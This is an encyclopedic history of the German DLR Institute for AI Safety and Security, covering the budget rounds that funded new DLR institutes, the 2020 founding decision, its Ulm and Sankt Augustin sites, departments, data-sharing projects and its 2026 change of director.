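# The founding and early history of the DLR Institute for AI Safety and Security

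## How federal money created new DLR institutes, 2016 to 2020

The DLR Institute for AI Safety and Security is a German public research institute that develops methods for making artificial intelligence (AI) reliable in operation and hard to attack. It has sites in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, and Ulm, in southern Germany. It is part of the German Aerospace Center (Deutsches Zentrum für Luft- und Raumfahrt, DLR), whose Senate decided on 3 December 2020 to found it (DLR, 2020). The institute officially opened on 22 November 2022, according to DLR's *Research for reliable and secure artificial intelligence* (2022).

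The German name is Institut für KI-Sicherheit, and *Sicherheit* can mean both safety and security. Safety means that the system works without dangerous faults, so that the camera software in an automated car, for example, does not overlook a pedestrian at dusk. Security means that nobody can break into the system, tamper with it or steal the personal data behind it. DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* makes the same distinction, between AI that is "flawless and reliable to operate" and AI that is protected against attacks from outside. The first English announcement, in 2020, left safety out of the name and called the new body an "Institute of Artificial Intelligence Security".

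DLR's origins go back to 1907. It does research in aeronautics, space, energy, transport, security and defence, and it houses the German space agency. It runs 51 institutes, facilities and competence centres at 30 locations. In 2024 it employed 11,786 people and had €1.7 billion in funding. The federal and state governments paid a little over half of that, and DLR raised the rest from third parties. The public share includes base funding, a yearly grant that keeps an institute running whether or not it wins any projects. A new institute needs this grant from its first day, and parliament plays a part in providing it.

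DLR is a registered association. Its General Assembly delegates essential tasks to a Senate of up to 33 members, who represent science, business, industry and the state in equal parts. DLR's *Organisation* describes the Senate as a supervisory body that meets twice a year. The Senate's chair is a state secretary (a senior official just below the minister) from the federal ministry responsible for DLR. From 2016 to 2020, the money for new institutes came through the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy.

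### How a founding usually works

DLR's announcements of its new institutes from 2016 onwards show a fairly regular sequence:

1. The Budget Committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, adds money for new DLR institutes to the next year's federal budget. It does this in November, at its final session on the budget.
2. The full Bundestag votes on the budget. Until then the committee's decision is provisional.
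3. Outside experts from science and industry review the scientific concepts.
4. The DLR Senate approves the founding, and the institutes can begin work.
5. The state that hosts an institute adds its own share to the yearly grant.

That share follows a general rule for the Helmholtz Association, the umbrella body of Germany's large national research centres, to which DLR belongs. The federal government and the host states in principle split the centres' operating and investment costs 90 to 10, according to the 2019 budget from the finance ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, one of the host states.

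In 2018 the Budget Committee funded an institute for quantum technologies in Ulm. Ulm University's *Quantum research for outer space* put its annual budget at around €11 million, with 90 per cent (about €9.9 million) from the federal government and 10 per cent (about €1.1 million) from the state of Baden-Württemberg. Under this rule, a state gets nine federal euros for each euro of its own, plus skilled jobs, which helps explain why states competed for these institutes.

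### 2016: six institutes become seven

On the evening of 10 November 2016 the Budget Committee approved €42 million for six new institutes. DLR (2016) listed the places the next day: Hamburg, Dresden, Augsburg, Jena, Oldenburg and Bremerhaven. Three of the six were for aviation and focused on the "virtual aircraft", a computer simulation good enough to replace part of the physical testing. Jena received an institute for large data sets, Bremerhaven one for the protection of ports and offshore wind farms, and Oldenburg one for energy systems, which was formed by moving an existing centre, NEXT ENERGY, into DLR.

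The Social Democrats (SPD) and their conservative partners in the governing coalition, the CDU/CSU, proposed the increase in the committee, according to the SPD parliamentary group's *Zusätzliche Mittel für Forschung und Innovation* (2016). The €42 million a year was part of a package of €82 million for research and innovation. Thomas Jurk, the group's spokesman on this part of the budget, said the aims were innovation, growth and jobs.

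Jurk came from Saxony, which had been working towards an institute for almost two years. The state's economics ministry, the Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Wirtschaft, Arbeit, Energie und Klimaschutz, described the effort on the night of the vote in *Neues Institut des DLR kommt nach Sachsen* (2016). Its minister, Martin Dulig, had asked the federal economics ministry for support in early 2015. The state government's coalition agreement included a software institute, and the draft state budget already set aside €5 million a year for it. The vote brought Saxony another €7.5 million. Dulig thanked Jurk above all, saying there would have been no majority without him. He also thanked Olaf Scholz, then mayor of Hamburg, which gained from the same vote.

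Jurk's exact influence on the decision remains uncertain, because people tend to credit their allies generously in a press release issued on the night of a success. Saxony's aims are clearer. Dulig praised the planned institute because it would work close to industry, and he pointed out that Saxon companies had helped write its concept from the start.

The choice of site formally lay with DLR, as the Saxon ministry noted, and the ministry expected DLR's Senate to make it on 24 November. But DLR and the SPD group were both already naming Dresden on 11 November, and the Senate did not approve the institutes until 28 June 2017.

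International experts, industry representatives and independent scientific institutions reviewed the concepts for the new institutes, in a process organised by the head office of the Helmholtz Association. They found that the plans fitted DLR's existing research, but recommended splitting the planned Hamburg institute, which covered both aircraft system architecture and maintenance, into two. The Senate agreed and divided the Hamburg money between them, which raised the number of new institutes from six to seven at no extra cost. DLR (2017) gave the yearly funding as €42 million from the federal government and €5 million from the host states, and said that DLR was now present in nine states.

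### 2018: Ulm, the Rhein-Sieg district and five other locations

Two years later the committee went further. On 8 November 2018 it released €63.4 million for seven institutes and facilities, subject to parliament's vote on the 2019 budget, as Physik Journal's *Quantentechnologie fürs All und mehr* (2018) reported. The list was:

- quantum technologies in Ulm
- satellite geodesy (measuring the Earth from orbit) and inertial sensors in Hannover
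- a competence centre for the Galileo navigation satellites in Oberpfaffenhofen
- space weather in Neustrelitz
- low-carbon industrial processes in Cottbus and Görlitz
- the protection of infrastructure on land in the Rhein-Sieg district
- a test centre for uncrewed aircraft in Cochstedt.

The SPD group gave different numbers. In SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Entscheidende Weichenstellungen für den Bundeshaushalt 2019* (2018), Jurk spoke of five new institutes plus the test centre in Cochstedt, and of €57.4 million a year in the economics ministry's budget. The SPD group left out Neustrelitz, which Physik Journal's list includes, and the two sums differ by €6.0 million. The difference may be the money for Neustrelitz, perhaps in some other part of the budget, but this is a guess, because neither the SPD group nor Physik Journal explained it.

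The Bundestag passed its resolution on 23 November 2018. Experts reviewed the concepts in April and May 2019, and the Senate approved all seven on 27 June 2019. By then the federal contribution was about €63 million a year and the host states were adding €7 million, in line with the 90 to 10 rule. DLR (2019) now counted sites in 12 of Germany's 16 states. The second site of the institute for industrial processes had changed from Görlitz to nearby Zittau.

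Every place on the committee's 2016 and 2018 lists kept its institute in the review that followed. The experts could change an institute's concept, as they did in Hamburg, but in practice members of parliament, ministries, state governments and DLR had already decided which regions would benefit.

Ulm University, for example, named two initiators of the DLR institute in Ulm, Wolfgang Schleich, who directed the university's institute of quantum physics, and Hansjörg Dittus, a member of DLR's Executive Board. The university's president thanked supporters in politics, "especially" Bundestag member Ronja Kemmer. Airbus, Bosch, Zeiss and other companies had also backed the plan, as had the local chamber of industry and commerce, which hoped the institute would draw talented scientists to the region. The state government had similar reasons to pay its share. Baden-Württemberg contributed about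 €8.4 million to DLR's base funding in 2020, and its economics minister, Nicole Hoffmeister-Kraut, described the institutes in Stuttgart, Lampoldshausen and Ulm as important partners for the state's companies, according to idw's *Wirtschaftsministerium unterstützt Deutsches Zentrum für Luft- und Raumfahrt mit 8,4 Millionen Euro*.

In Saxony the argument was about regional balance. Dulig welcomed the new institute as good news for Lusatia, a coal-mining region on the Polish border with a weak economy. In *Ansiedlung des Zentrums für Schienenverkehrsforschung in Dresden spricht für Standort Sachsen!* (2018), the Saxon ministry's statement on that night's decisions, he also recalled a federal promise to bring more important institutions to the eastern states. He credited Jurk, who represented Görlitz, with bringing a separate railway research centre to Dresden instead of western Germany, where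 it was first planned.

The 2018 list included new DLR institutes in Ulm and the Rhein-Sieg district, both of which later became homes of the AI institute. In the Rhein-Sieg district, DLR placed its Institute for the Protection of Terrestrial Infrastructures in the town of Sankt Augustin, according to an announcement on the space news site Copernical.

### 2019: Geesthacht and Oldenburg

In the next, smaller round, on 14 November 2019, the Budget Committee approved money for an institute of maritime energy systems in Geesthacht, near Hamburg, and an institute of systems engineering for future mobility in Oldenburg. DLR (2020) put the federal share at more than €22 million a year and the contribution of the two host states, Schleswig-Holstein and Lower Saxony, at another €2 million.

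The institute in Geesthacht was to receive €15 million a year from the federal government and employ about 90 researchers. Norbert Brackmann, who announced this, had pushed for the institute as the federal government's coordinator for the maritime economy and was also active in local politics there. In his statement, published by the local news site Herzogtum direkt (*Brackmann*, 2019), he justified the site by the town's existing Helmholtz research centre, which worked on hydrogen storage, and by the many ties to universities in Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein. He was just as enthusiastic about the effects on the region: a small campus for start-ups, new companies, and scientists who might settle there with their families.

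The state's tenth mattered in this case because the committee had tied the money to a contribution from Schleswig-Holstein, which was missing for half a year. The committee did not release the funds until May 2020, once the state government had agreed to pay, according to a statement by the SPD member of parliament Nina Scheer in Herzogtum direkt's *Scheer* (2020). DLR's own account combines the two steps, dating both the approval and the release to November 2019.

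Like the 2017 institute, the one in Oldenburg grew out of existing work. The computer science institute OFFIS had worked with DLR on transport for years, and its whole transport division now moved to DLR. Lower Saxony's science ministry (Niedersächsisches Ministerium für Wissenschaft und Kultur) expected more than 60 scientists and base funding of €8 million a year. In *DLR-Institut in Oldenburg rückt näher* (2019), it said the move would make the cooperation permanent and the research more visible. The Senate approved both institutes on 23 June 2020.

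### 2020: the coal regions

By this point the three November decisions had added roughly €127 million a year in federal money to DLR's budget. The fourth set of institutes came instead from a package of laws that parliament passed to help coal-mining regions build up other work, after Germany decided to stop burning coal for electricity. Part of that package, the *Investitionsgesetz Kohleregionen* (2020), lists new DLR facilities by subject and place: an institute for alternative fuels, especially solar ones, in Jülich, an institute for lower-emission aircraft engines in Cottbus, and facilities for electric flight in Aachen, Merzbrück and Cochstedt. DLR's base funding for 2020 would rise by €40 million to pay for them, according to the economics ministry, as reported by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2020).

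For Cottbus this was the second DLR institute in two years, after the one for industrial processes. The regional news site Niederlausitz aktuell published the plans of the local technical university, which would work closely with the new institute. The institute was to start small, grow to about 110 staff and perhaps reach 148 by the end of the decade. Brandenburg's science minister, Manja Schüle, spoke of both climate protection and new prospects for the state's industry, with the engine maker Rolls-Royce as a research partner.

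The order of events also changed. In the earlier rounds, the Senate had waited until the money was available. This time it gave its approval on 23 June 2020, before the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, passed the law on 3 July, according to Solar Daily's *New DLR institutes will investigate solar-chemical fuels* (2020). That December the Senate again acted first, approving the AI institute subject to a decision by parliament.

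## The decision of December 2020 and the choice of Ulm and Sankt Augustin

On 3 December 2020, the DLR Senate decided to place the new institute in two towns more than 300 kilometres apart, Sankt Augustin in North Rhine-Westphalia and Ulm in Baden-Württemberg. DLR planned to bring together its existing work on AI security and to develop methods for using AI safely in aeronautics, space, energy and transport. The plan also included ethical, legal and social questions.

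Anke Kaysser-Pyzalla, the chair of DLR's Executive Board, explained the decision by saying that AI was a key technology, but that its introduction in aviation and transport would largely depend on reliable proof that it was secure enough. Software that recognises a runway in nearly every test image may still be useless to an aircraft maker if nobody can show how it will behave on images it has never processed. Kaysser-Pyzalla also said DLR was ideally placed to lead this field for Germany.

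### The federal AI strategy

The federal government was also expanding its support for AI. Its cabinet had adopted a national AI strategy on 15 November 2018 and planned to spend €3 billion on it. In June 2020 the governing coalition added €2 billion as part of its pandemic stimulus package, which brought the total to €5 billion by 2025. The government updated the strategy in December 2020 (German Federal Government, 2020), the same month as the Senate's decision.

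A short passage on aviation in the update is close to Kaysser-Pyzalla's argument. According to the passage, researchers were looking for ways to follow how a learning algorithm reaches its decisions in safety-critical uses, and pilotless aircraft would need special protection against cyberattacks.

The annex's list of next steps includes 28 research measures. One is to expand DLR's research and development on "safe and secure AI systems in infrastructures of systemic economic relevance", presumably those such as power grids and transport networks, whose failure would hurt the whole economy. The list does not mention a new institute, a town or a sum of money, but the subject and timing match so closely that the government very probably had the new institute in mind.

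The government's emphasis differed slightly from DLR's. Kaysser-Pyzalla talked about getting AI into aircraft and vehicles, while the government was concerned with infrastructure essential to the economy. Anna Christmann, the federal aerospace coordinator, returned to the government's reasoning at the opening in November 2022, when she said that the economy increasingly depended on AI-driven infrastructures, which had to work reliably at all times.

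DLR was only one of several organisations the government wanted to involve. Other measures on the same list, none of them tied to DLR, include more research on the safety, security and robustness of AI, new tools for testing AI systems, and a funding programme for "reliable and trustworthy AI".

### A decision before parliament's

DLR's announcement ended with a condition: the decision was still "subject to a ruling by the German Federal Parliament". DLR did not explain which ruling it meant, but the obvious candidate is the federal budget for 2021, which was then in its last weeks of debate:

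- On 25 September 2020 the government submitted its draft budget, according to Rehberg, Rohde and colleagues (2020), in *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, the Budget Committee's report.
- On 26 November the committee held its final session on the budget.
- On 3 December the DLR Senate approved the AI institute.
- On 4 December parliament issued the committee's report and its last amendments, which the full Bundestag still had to adopt.

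In the rounds of 2016, 2018 and 2019, the Senate gave its approval more than seven months after the committee's final session, but in 2020 it did so after one week. That left little time for the usual outside review, which DLR's announcement of the AI institute does not mention. Experts may have looked at the concept earlier in 2020, or DLR may have planned a review for later.

The Senate acted on the coal-region institutes only ten days before parliament did, and the law already named the institutes and their locations. The AI institute had only a line in a strategy paper, which was a much weaker commitment.

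### The missing sum

No published figure for the institute's first budget could be found, nor the date parliament released the money. DLR gave no sum in 2020 or at the opening in 2022.

Before the committee's final session, the finance ministry sent it a list of late changes to the draft budget, *Vorlage des Bundesministeriums der Finanzen Nr. 240/2020* (2020). Sixteen pages of it concern the economics ministry, which paid DLR's federal grant. They include €50 million for a new car industry fund, another €40 million for ventilation systems and future commitments for the world expo in Osaka, but nothing for DLR. *Bundeshaushalt 2021* (2020), the conservative CDU/CSU parliamentary group's summary of the changes made in parliament, includes items as small as €5 million. It lists three new Fraunhofer research centres and the expansion of a Helmholtz institute in Saarbrücken, but no DLR institute.

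The committee could still have added the money on its own initiative, because it did not simply accept the ministry's proposals. The ministry proposed an extra €100,000 for a group of associations and think tanks that inform the public about foreign and security policy. Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergänzung zu den Beschlussempfehlungen des Haushaltsausschusses* (2020) shows that the committee approved almost €1 million. If the governing parties proposed the money in the committee, as they had in 2016, it should be among the committee's amendments to the economics ministry's budget.

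The money may instead have been in the government's draft since September, in which case no list of changes would contain it. Or it may have come from the extra €2 billion for AI. The government was still working out how to distribute that money in December 2020, which would explain why the Senate could not yet count on it.

DLR's announcements fit either of these better than a new approval by the committee. In 2016 DLR announced the committee's approval the next day and thanked the economics ministry for its support, but its announcement of the AI institute mentions neither the committee nor any money. This is weak evidence, since press offices leave things out for many reasons.

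The planned budgets and staff numbers for the earlier institutes in Geesthacht and Oldenburg work out at roughly €130,000 to €170,000 a year per researcher. In 2022 DLR was planning for up to 120 employees at the two AI sites. At the same rates, 120 employees would cost roughly €16 million to €20 million a year. The yearly grant would be smaller if DLR's figure included people paid from project money.

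### Why Ulm

When DLR announced the decision, it gave no reason for choosing either town. The reasons on record date from the opening two years later, and any other explanation is an inference from what was already in the two towns.

For Ulm there is also some indirect evidence from the time. On 18 November 2020, two weeks before the Senate's decision, Baden-Württemberg's economics minister, Nicole Hoffmeister-Kraut, announced €8.4 million in state funding for DLR. The money was not meant for the AI institute, but in the ministry's statement on idw she said the state wanted to invest in digitalisation, AI, hydrogen, fuel cells and quantum technology. She called the DLR institutes an essential pillar of the state's strategy for putting these technologies to use.

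At the opening in 2022 she used almost the same words about the AI institute, calling it "an essential pillar in our state's strategy" for AI and quantum computing, DLR reported, so the phrase does little to explain why this institute went to Ulm. She also gave more specific reasons. She said the institute would help the state's mobility and capital goods industries, which in Baden-Württemberg largely make cars and machines, and that the DLR campus in Ulm was an "ideal innovation space" for its researchers.

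The campus is a plausible reason for choosing Ulm. The AI institute's site there is next to two other DLR institutes, one for engineering thermodynamics and one for quantum technologies. The quantum institute is the more useful neighbour because some of the AI researchers in Ulm study how quantum computers could be used for machine learning.

DLR had two other sites in the state, Stuttgart and Lampoldshausen, so having a DLR campus did not set Ulm apart. Stuttgart is much closer to Tübingen, where the federal government already supported a large centre for AI research, and would have been the more natural choice if closeness to AI researchers had been the main concern. The quantum institute is therefore the best available explanation for the choice of Ulm, and it fits the way Hoffmeister-Kraut paired AI with quantum computing in 2022.

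Local politics may have helped too. The university had thanked Ronja Kemmer, the member of parliament for Ulm, for supporting the quantum institute. She was also the CDU/CSU's spokesperson on parliament's study commission on AI, so she had good reason to care about both the subject and the town. The commission presented its final report in October 2020, and the Bundestag finished debating it on 5 November, four weeks before the Senate's decision. Kemmer joined the opening online in 2022, when the institute's sign was unveiled, according to a photo caption from DLR (2022).

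None of this shows that she had a part in the decision. Members of parliament often attend openings that concern their constituencies, and DLR did not credit her in its 2020 and 2022 announcements. Her parliamentary group, which had reason to advertise a success, left the institute out of its budget summary.

### Why Sankt Augustin

Sankt Augustin, a much smaller town than Ulm, had the stronger connection to AI research. The federal strategy lists Dortmund and Sankt Augustin together as one of six national centres of excellence for AI. Four others are in Berlin, Dresden/Leipzig, Munich and Tübingen, and the sixth is the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence. Sankt Augustin is on the list because the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) is based there. The government wanted to connect the six centres with new "application hubs" in a network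 of at least twelve. It also wanted to fund the five university-based centres permanently if they passed a scientific evaluation.

The German Federal Government also warned that a shortage of specialists was making it harder to establish AI research in places without an existing focus on AI. German companies that used AI and were looking for AI staff in 2019 failed to fill 43 per cent of those vacancies. A new institute in Sankt Augustin could find partners and experienced people nearby, although it would have to compete with Fraunhofer for them.

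The other attraction was DLR's Institute for the Protection of Terrestrial Infrastructures, which the Senate had approved in 2019. According to the announcement on Copernical, it studies the security of power grids, water supplies, hospitals and transport networks. These are very close to the "infrastructures of systemic economic relevance" in the AI strategy. Its researchers' knowledge of how power grids fail would be useful to colleagues studying whether AI can safely help run them. But the institute was still new in December 2020, and Kaysser-Pyzalla did not officially open it until late 2021.

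Both of these reasons are inferences. At the 2022 opening, North Rhine-Westphalia's economics minister, Mona Neubaur, spoke mainly about how AI could help the state change administration, production and logistics while saving energy, and she wanted this to happen safely and reliably. She praised DLR for opening the institute "in the most suitable locations" but did not explain what made them suitable. Neubaur had only become minister in June 2022, so her remarks are not evidence of why the locations were chosen in 2020.

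It is harder to explain why DLR needed two towns for one institute. With two sites, two states could share the cost that a host state normally carries, and both could claim the institute as theirs. Both towns had also gained a DLR institute in the 2018 round, so DLR was already setting up offices and hiring there. DLR later assigned safety to Ulm and security to Sankt Augustin, but its 2020 announcement describes a single programme for both sites. DLR may have planned the split from the beginning, or it may have worked it out after the locations were settled.

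### 2020 or 2021?

The institute's founding can be dated to 2020 or 2021, depending on which step is counted. The 2020 date is based on the Senate's decision. Ruhr University Bochum's *Frank Köster appointed Professor of AI Safety and Security* also lists Köster as the institute's founding director "since 2020". The Senate made its decision only four weeks before the end of that year, so DLR either appointed him very quickly or had chosen him in advance. The CV gives only years, so it is unclear which.

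The institute's founding can also be dated to 2021, because it did not really exist in December 2020. DLR wrote at the time that it was "planning to set up" an institute, and parliament still had to agree. If the money came with the 2021 budget, as seems likely, the institute could not have spent any of it before January.

In its announcement of 22 November 2022, DLR wrote that the institute had been established "almost two years ago", which fits 3 December 2020 and the first weeks of 2021 equally well. The most accurate description is that DLR decided to found the institute in 2020 and began to build it up in 2021.

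## Building up staff, departments and projects from 2021

DLR put Frank Köster in charge of building the institute. He was a computer scientist who had worked at DLR's Institute of Transportation Systems since 2007, mostly on automated driving. PROSTEP, a software company that interviewed him in early 2022, wrote that he became director in December 2020. The Senate made its decision that same month, so DLR had probably chosen him in advance.

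Köster came from Oldenburg, where he had studied and then worked at OFFIS, the computer science institute whose transport division later moved to DLR. In his doctorate, finished in 2001, he used data mining to analyse computer simulations. At DLR he first led research groups on driver assistance and on simulators, and ran the automotive department from 2009 to 2015. By 2020 he headed business development for cars, railways, public transport and traffic management, according to his CV from Ruhr University Bochum.

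In his work on automated driving, Köster had already dealt with the problem of testing a system that will meet more situations than anyone can try out in advance. This problem became central to the new institute. Simulation is part of the answer. He told PROSTEP that developers would use it to generate much of their training data, and that the simulated streets had to keep up with real ones, for example when a city turns part of a road into a bike lane.

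The other part is to limit where the system may operate to known conditions, which engineers call the "operational design domain". Köster doubted that cars needed to drive themselves everywhere. A city can automate a shuttle between the outskirts and the centre because the operator knows the route and can plan for its dangers. Automated driving would be far harder in the narrow streets of central Braunschweig, where he lived.

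The institute's researchers have since applied the same idea to aircraft. DLR's list of the institute's publications, *Einträge mit Themengebiet "Institut für KI-Sicherheit"*, includes a 2022 conference contribution on operational design domains for urban air mobility, such as air taxis. A 2024 paper co-authored by Köster is about monitoring such a domain when AI is used in aviation.

### Planned and actual staff

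At the opening in November 2022, DLR planned for up to 75 employees in Ulm and 45 in Sankt Augustin, but did not mention how many people already worked there. No yearly headcount for the institute could be found. DLR's *Personnel* has totals for the whole organisation, which grew from 10,658 employees in 2022 to 11,180 in 2023, but no figures for single institutes.

The only actual count, from an undated DLR photo caption, is 110 employees doing research in Ulm across three institutes, which worked on quantum technologies, AI and batteries. If the AI institute had already reached 75, the other two would have had just 35 between them. That seems too few, because the quantum institute's planned budget of around €11 million a year would pay for roughly twice that many on its own. So the AI institute was probably still well short of its Ulm target at the time, unless the quantum institute had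 also been slow to hire.

DLR was still recruiting in 2026. Its vacancy *Research Associate (f/m/x)*, for work on how people and AI systems interact, offered a two-year contract from 1 July 2026 that DLR could extend or make permanent.

The publication list has 204 entries and gives some idea of who joined. Besides papers on cars and aircraft, it includes forecasts of food shortages, work on turbulence and a study of how often hot, bright stars have companions. An astronomer on the star study also co-wrote a paper on data quality for trustworthy AI. DLR had said in 2020 that the institute would bring together its existing AI work, and some researchers evidently brought their older subjects with them.

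### Two sites, five departments

In 2022 DLR assigned AI safety to Ulm and AI security to Sankt Augustin. Researchers in Ulm were to develop test methods, for example for the software an automated car uses to recognise its surroundings, and study how people can work with systems that keep learning. They were also to build reliable hardware and software for AI and investigate machine learning on quantum computers. Researchers in Sankt Augustin were to work on ways of using sensitive data without exposing them and on tracing how an AI system reaches its decisions.

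The institute now has five departments:

| Department | Site | Head | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Engineering | Ulm | Sven Hallerbach | Development and test methods |
| Execution Environments & Innovative Computing Methods | Ulm | Hans-Martin Rieser | The hardware and software on which AI runs |
| Algorithms & Hybrid Solutions | Sankt Augustin | Arne Raulf | Algorithms that people can check and explain |
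| Safety-Critical Data Infrastructures | Sankt Augustin | Michael Karl | Secure exchange of data |
| Business Development & Strategy | Sankt Augustin | Simon Odrowski | Ethics, law, society and technology transfer |

DLR gives differing accounts of how many departments the institute has. The institute's main page lists four scientific departments and treats the strategy unit as support, while *About us* lists five departments. *Sankt Augustin* counts the strategy unit as a scientific department. The management and administration are also in Sankt Augustin, although DLR had planned to locate more than 60 per cent of the jobs in Ulm.

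**AI Engineering** develops procedures for engineers who build AI into vehicles, aircraft or critical infrastructure. DLR's *AI Engineering* emphasises tests that cover a system's whole life. These are needed because developers now often improve an AI product after customers have started using it, as Köster explained in an interview with IAV, an engineering company that works for the car industry. Each improvement can introduce new faults, so testing safety only before the launch is no longer enough. The institute set up a laboratory project, AI in the Loop, to work on this problem.

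The project used service robots that picked up guests from the lift and drove through crowds. Köster told IAV that robots were not really the institute's subject, but that they made its work easier to understand. They also illustrate its difficulties. A robot should recognise an overturned chair, or notice somebody on the ground who may be ill. It should also cope with deliberate deception, such as a special T-shirt pattern that can make camera software misread what is in front of it. Köster wanted to find out whether other sensors could make up for this.

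By March 2025 the department was also working on Safe AI Engineering, a project to develop methods and standards for automated driving in Germany, according to DLR (2025). In aviation, Hallerbach and his colleagues have worked on an AI-based version of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions.

**Execution Environments & Innovative Computing Methods**, Rieser's department, tries to secure whole systems, from mainframes to mobile devices, because even a faultless algorithm is of little use if an attacker controls the computer it runs on. It also adapts AI to devices with little computing power. DLR's *Execution Environments & Innovative Computing Methods* includes quantum computers in the department's work, both as a tool for machine learning and as something attackers might use one day. In July 2025 Rieser and a colleague, Lautaro Hickmann, used a game on an arcade machine to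 show the Bundestag member Ronja Kemmer how quantum AI differs from ordinary AI. DLR's report on the visit, *Research meets politics* (2025), describes faster learning as a promise of the technology and gives no results.

This department was probably once called the "department for AI platforms". An undated DLR job notice, *Researcher (m/f/x) innovative AI and Security*, uses that name for a department in Ulm that worked on AI for embedded devices and quantum computers, and lists Rieser as the contact. The site, subject and contact all match, though DLR may have changed the department's tasks along with its name.

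**Algorithms & Hybrid Solutions** looks for ways to prove that an algorithm works correctly and to explain why it suggests a particular solution. "Hybrid" means combining methods that learn from data, which are hard to interpret, with explicit rules that people can read. For example, a neural network might recognise a traffic sign, while a written rule determines what the car must do next. DLR's *Algorithms & Hybrid Solutions* also lists human observations and experience as things to combine.

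In July 2025, Raulf and two colleagues presented a driving simulator called OneVision to a visitor from Baden-Württemberg's economics ministry. It uses a single camera to estimate the driver's emotional state, and can switch on automated driving if the driver seems stressed or overwhelmed. The simulator also shows ways to protect the biometric data that such a camera collects. DLR's *Safe AI technologies impress during ministry visit* (2025) praises the system's high reliability but gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how well the system works.

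**Safety-Critical Data Infrastructures** studies how organisations can share data without losing control of them, and how they can detect deliberate or accidental tampering. It also investigates how poor data affect an AI system, according to DLR's *Safety-Critical Data Infrastructures*. For a 2025 bachelor's thesis on the institute's publication list, a student deliberately corrupted data to test how well a model could still find the tip of a crack.

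**Business Development & Strategy** handles technology transfer, public relations, and research on ethical, legal and social questions. DLR's *Business Development & Strategy* lists sociology, psychology, philosophy and law among the institute's disciplines, alongside computer science, mathematics, physics and engineering. The institute's legal publications from 2025 include a book on the new European product liability rules and a comparison of data transfer law in the European Union and China.

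These departments divide safety and security between Ulm and Sankt Augustin less clearly than DLR's 2022 announcement suggested. Rieser's researchers in Ulm work on cyberattacks, and Raulf's in Sankt Augustin work on both safety and security. DLR also advertised the 2026 vacancy for both towns, although research on how people and AI interact had originally belonged to Ulm.

### Gaia-X 4 Future Mobility and Catena-X

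The institute's first large projects were about sharing data. Gaia-X is a European initiative to build the legal and technical basis for a decentralised data economy, in which companies exchange data without storing it all on one provider's platform. The institute coordinates Gaia-X 4 Future Mobility, a family of projects that applies Gaia-X to transport. By November 2022, the projects had more than 80 participants from research and industry. Coordinating them was a big role for an institute less than two years old, and Köster's years in transport business development presumably helped.

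The institute participates in Catena-X, a project that connects companies in the car industry, from suppliers to manufacturers, through common standards for exchanging data.

Both projects appeal to an AI institute because of the data. Köster told PROSTEP that shared data spaces could give a company access to far more data than it could collect alone. DLR's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the example of servicing vehicles and machines according to their condition instead of at fixed intervals. A supplier might notice that a part wears out early in cold regions, but only if it can get data from the cars that contain the part. The owners of those cars may not want to share a record of everywhere they have driven.

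### Compute-to-data at the opening

The institute's opening took place on 22 November 2022, partly online. Köster and Klaus Hamacher, the deputy chair of DLR's Executive Board, unveiled the institute's sign in Sankt Augustin, according to a DLR photo caption. DLR gave two demonstrations at the event. In one, a robot steered around obstacles in front of the stage. The other used a vehicle and a method called compute-to-data.

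Normally, a company that wants to analyse data from a car copies them to its own servers, and the driver has to trust the company not to use them for anything else. Compute-to-data avoids the copy by running the analysis where the data already are. In the demonstration it worked like this:

1. The vehicle collected data while driving.
2. Specialised algorithms evaluated the data, and the sensitive data never left the vehicle.
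3. The results became available online through Gaia-X.
4. People in the vehicle could call up the results too.

A car that checks the road surface, for instance, could report a pothole without sending the video, which may show the faces of passers-by. DLR classes the method as a privacy-enhancing technology because the data stay with the user. The company deltaDAO developed an application of it within Gaia-X 4 Future Mobility.

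The method is limited because its results can also reveal private information. A list of potholes with exact times would show where the car had been and when. Somebody therefore has to check what an algorithm is allowed to send before it runs, and DLR's short account of the demonstration does not cover this step.

The institute has also worked on federated learning, a related method in which several parties train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Its researchers published demonstration software for this in 2024.

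The main outcome of Gaia-X 4 Future Mobility is a data platform called Base-X, which the project partners first presented at the Hannover Messe trade fair in 2024. A year later, Moritz Eckert demonstrated in Ulm how local authorities could use it. Developers in Hamburg had written an algorithm that detects road damage, and the platform allowed Ulm to use it too. DLR reported that the algorithm was just as reliable there, again without giving figures. If the same is true in other towns, small ones could use such software without paying to develop it.

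### The change of director in 2026

In July 2025 Köster was still presenting the institute to visitors as its director. In December he became professor of AI safety and security at Ruhr University Bochum, and his professorship in Oldenburg ended the same year. The new post is a joint appointment under the "Jülich model", in which a university appoints a professor and then grants leave to work at a research centre. He was meant to hold it alongside his job at DLR. On 3 February 2026 the university wrote that he "continues to serve as the founding director".

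By 30 May 2026, however, DLR's website listed Michael Felderer as the institute's acting director, so the change probably took place between February and May. Neither the exact date nor the reason could be found. The move to Bochum does not explain the change, since Köster was supposed to hold both posts.

Felderer was already director of DLR's Institute of Software Technology. He took up that post on 1 January 2023, when the institute had around 140 employees at seven locations, according to DLR's *New director for the Institute of Software Technology, Professor Dr. Michael Felderer* (2023). The post includes a professorship at the University of Cologne. His research is close to the AI institute's work. DLR's *Head of Institute* lists AI engineering, trustworthy AI, software for quantum computing, and the safety and security of software. He also knew Sankt Augustin, one of the AI institute's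 two sites, because the Institute of Software Technology has three working groups there, two on quantum computing and one on intelligent software.

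## How the mission was stated, and how it changed by 2026

In December 2020, DLR listed aeronautics first among the fields the new institute would work for. Six years later, DLR described the institute's contribution as "primarily for ground-based transport systems", meaning road, rail and water. The table compares the 2020 announcement, the release from the November 2022 opening, and the institute's web page as of 4 December 2026.

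| | December 2020 | November 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Aviation and transport need proof that AI is secure enough | AI is already part of everyday life and must be secure and transparent | Transport companies depend on reliable AI and on data from many owners |
| Fields of use | Aeronautics, space, energy, transport | The same fields, plus industry and shared data | Mainly ground transport, but also energy, aerospace, industry and the data economy |
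| Promised result | Methods and algorithms for using AI safely and reliably | AI applications and shared data spaces that work reliably and resist attack | Help in bringing AI products to market responsibly |
| Ethics, law and society | "A significant role" | Important fields of research | "Social and regulatory frameworks" |

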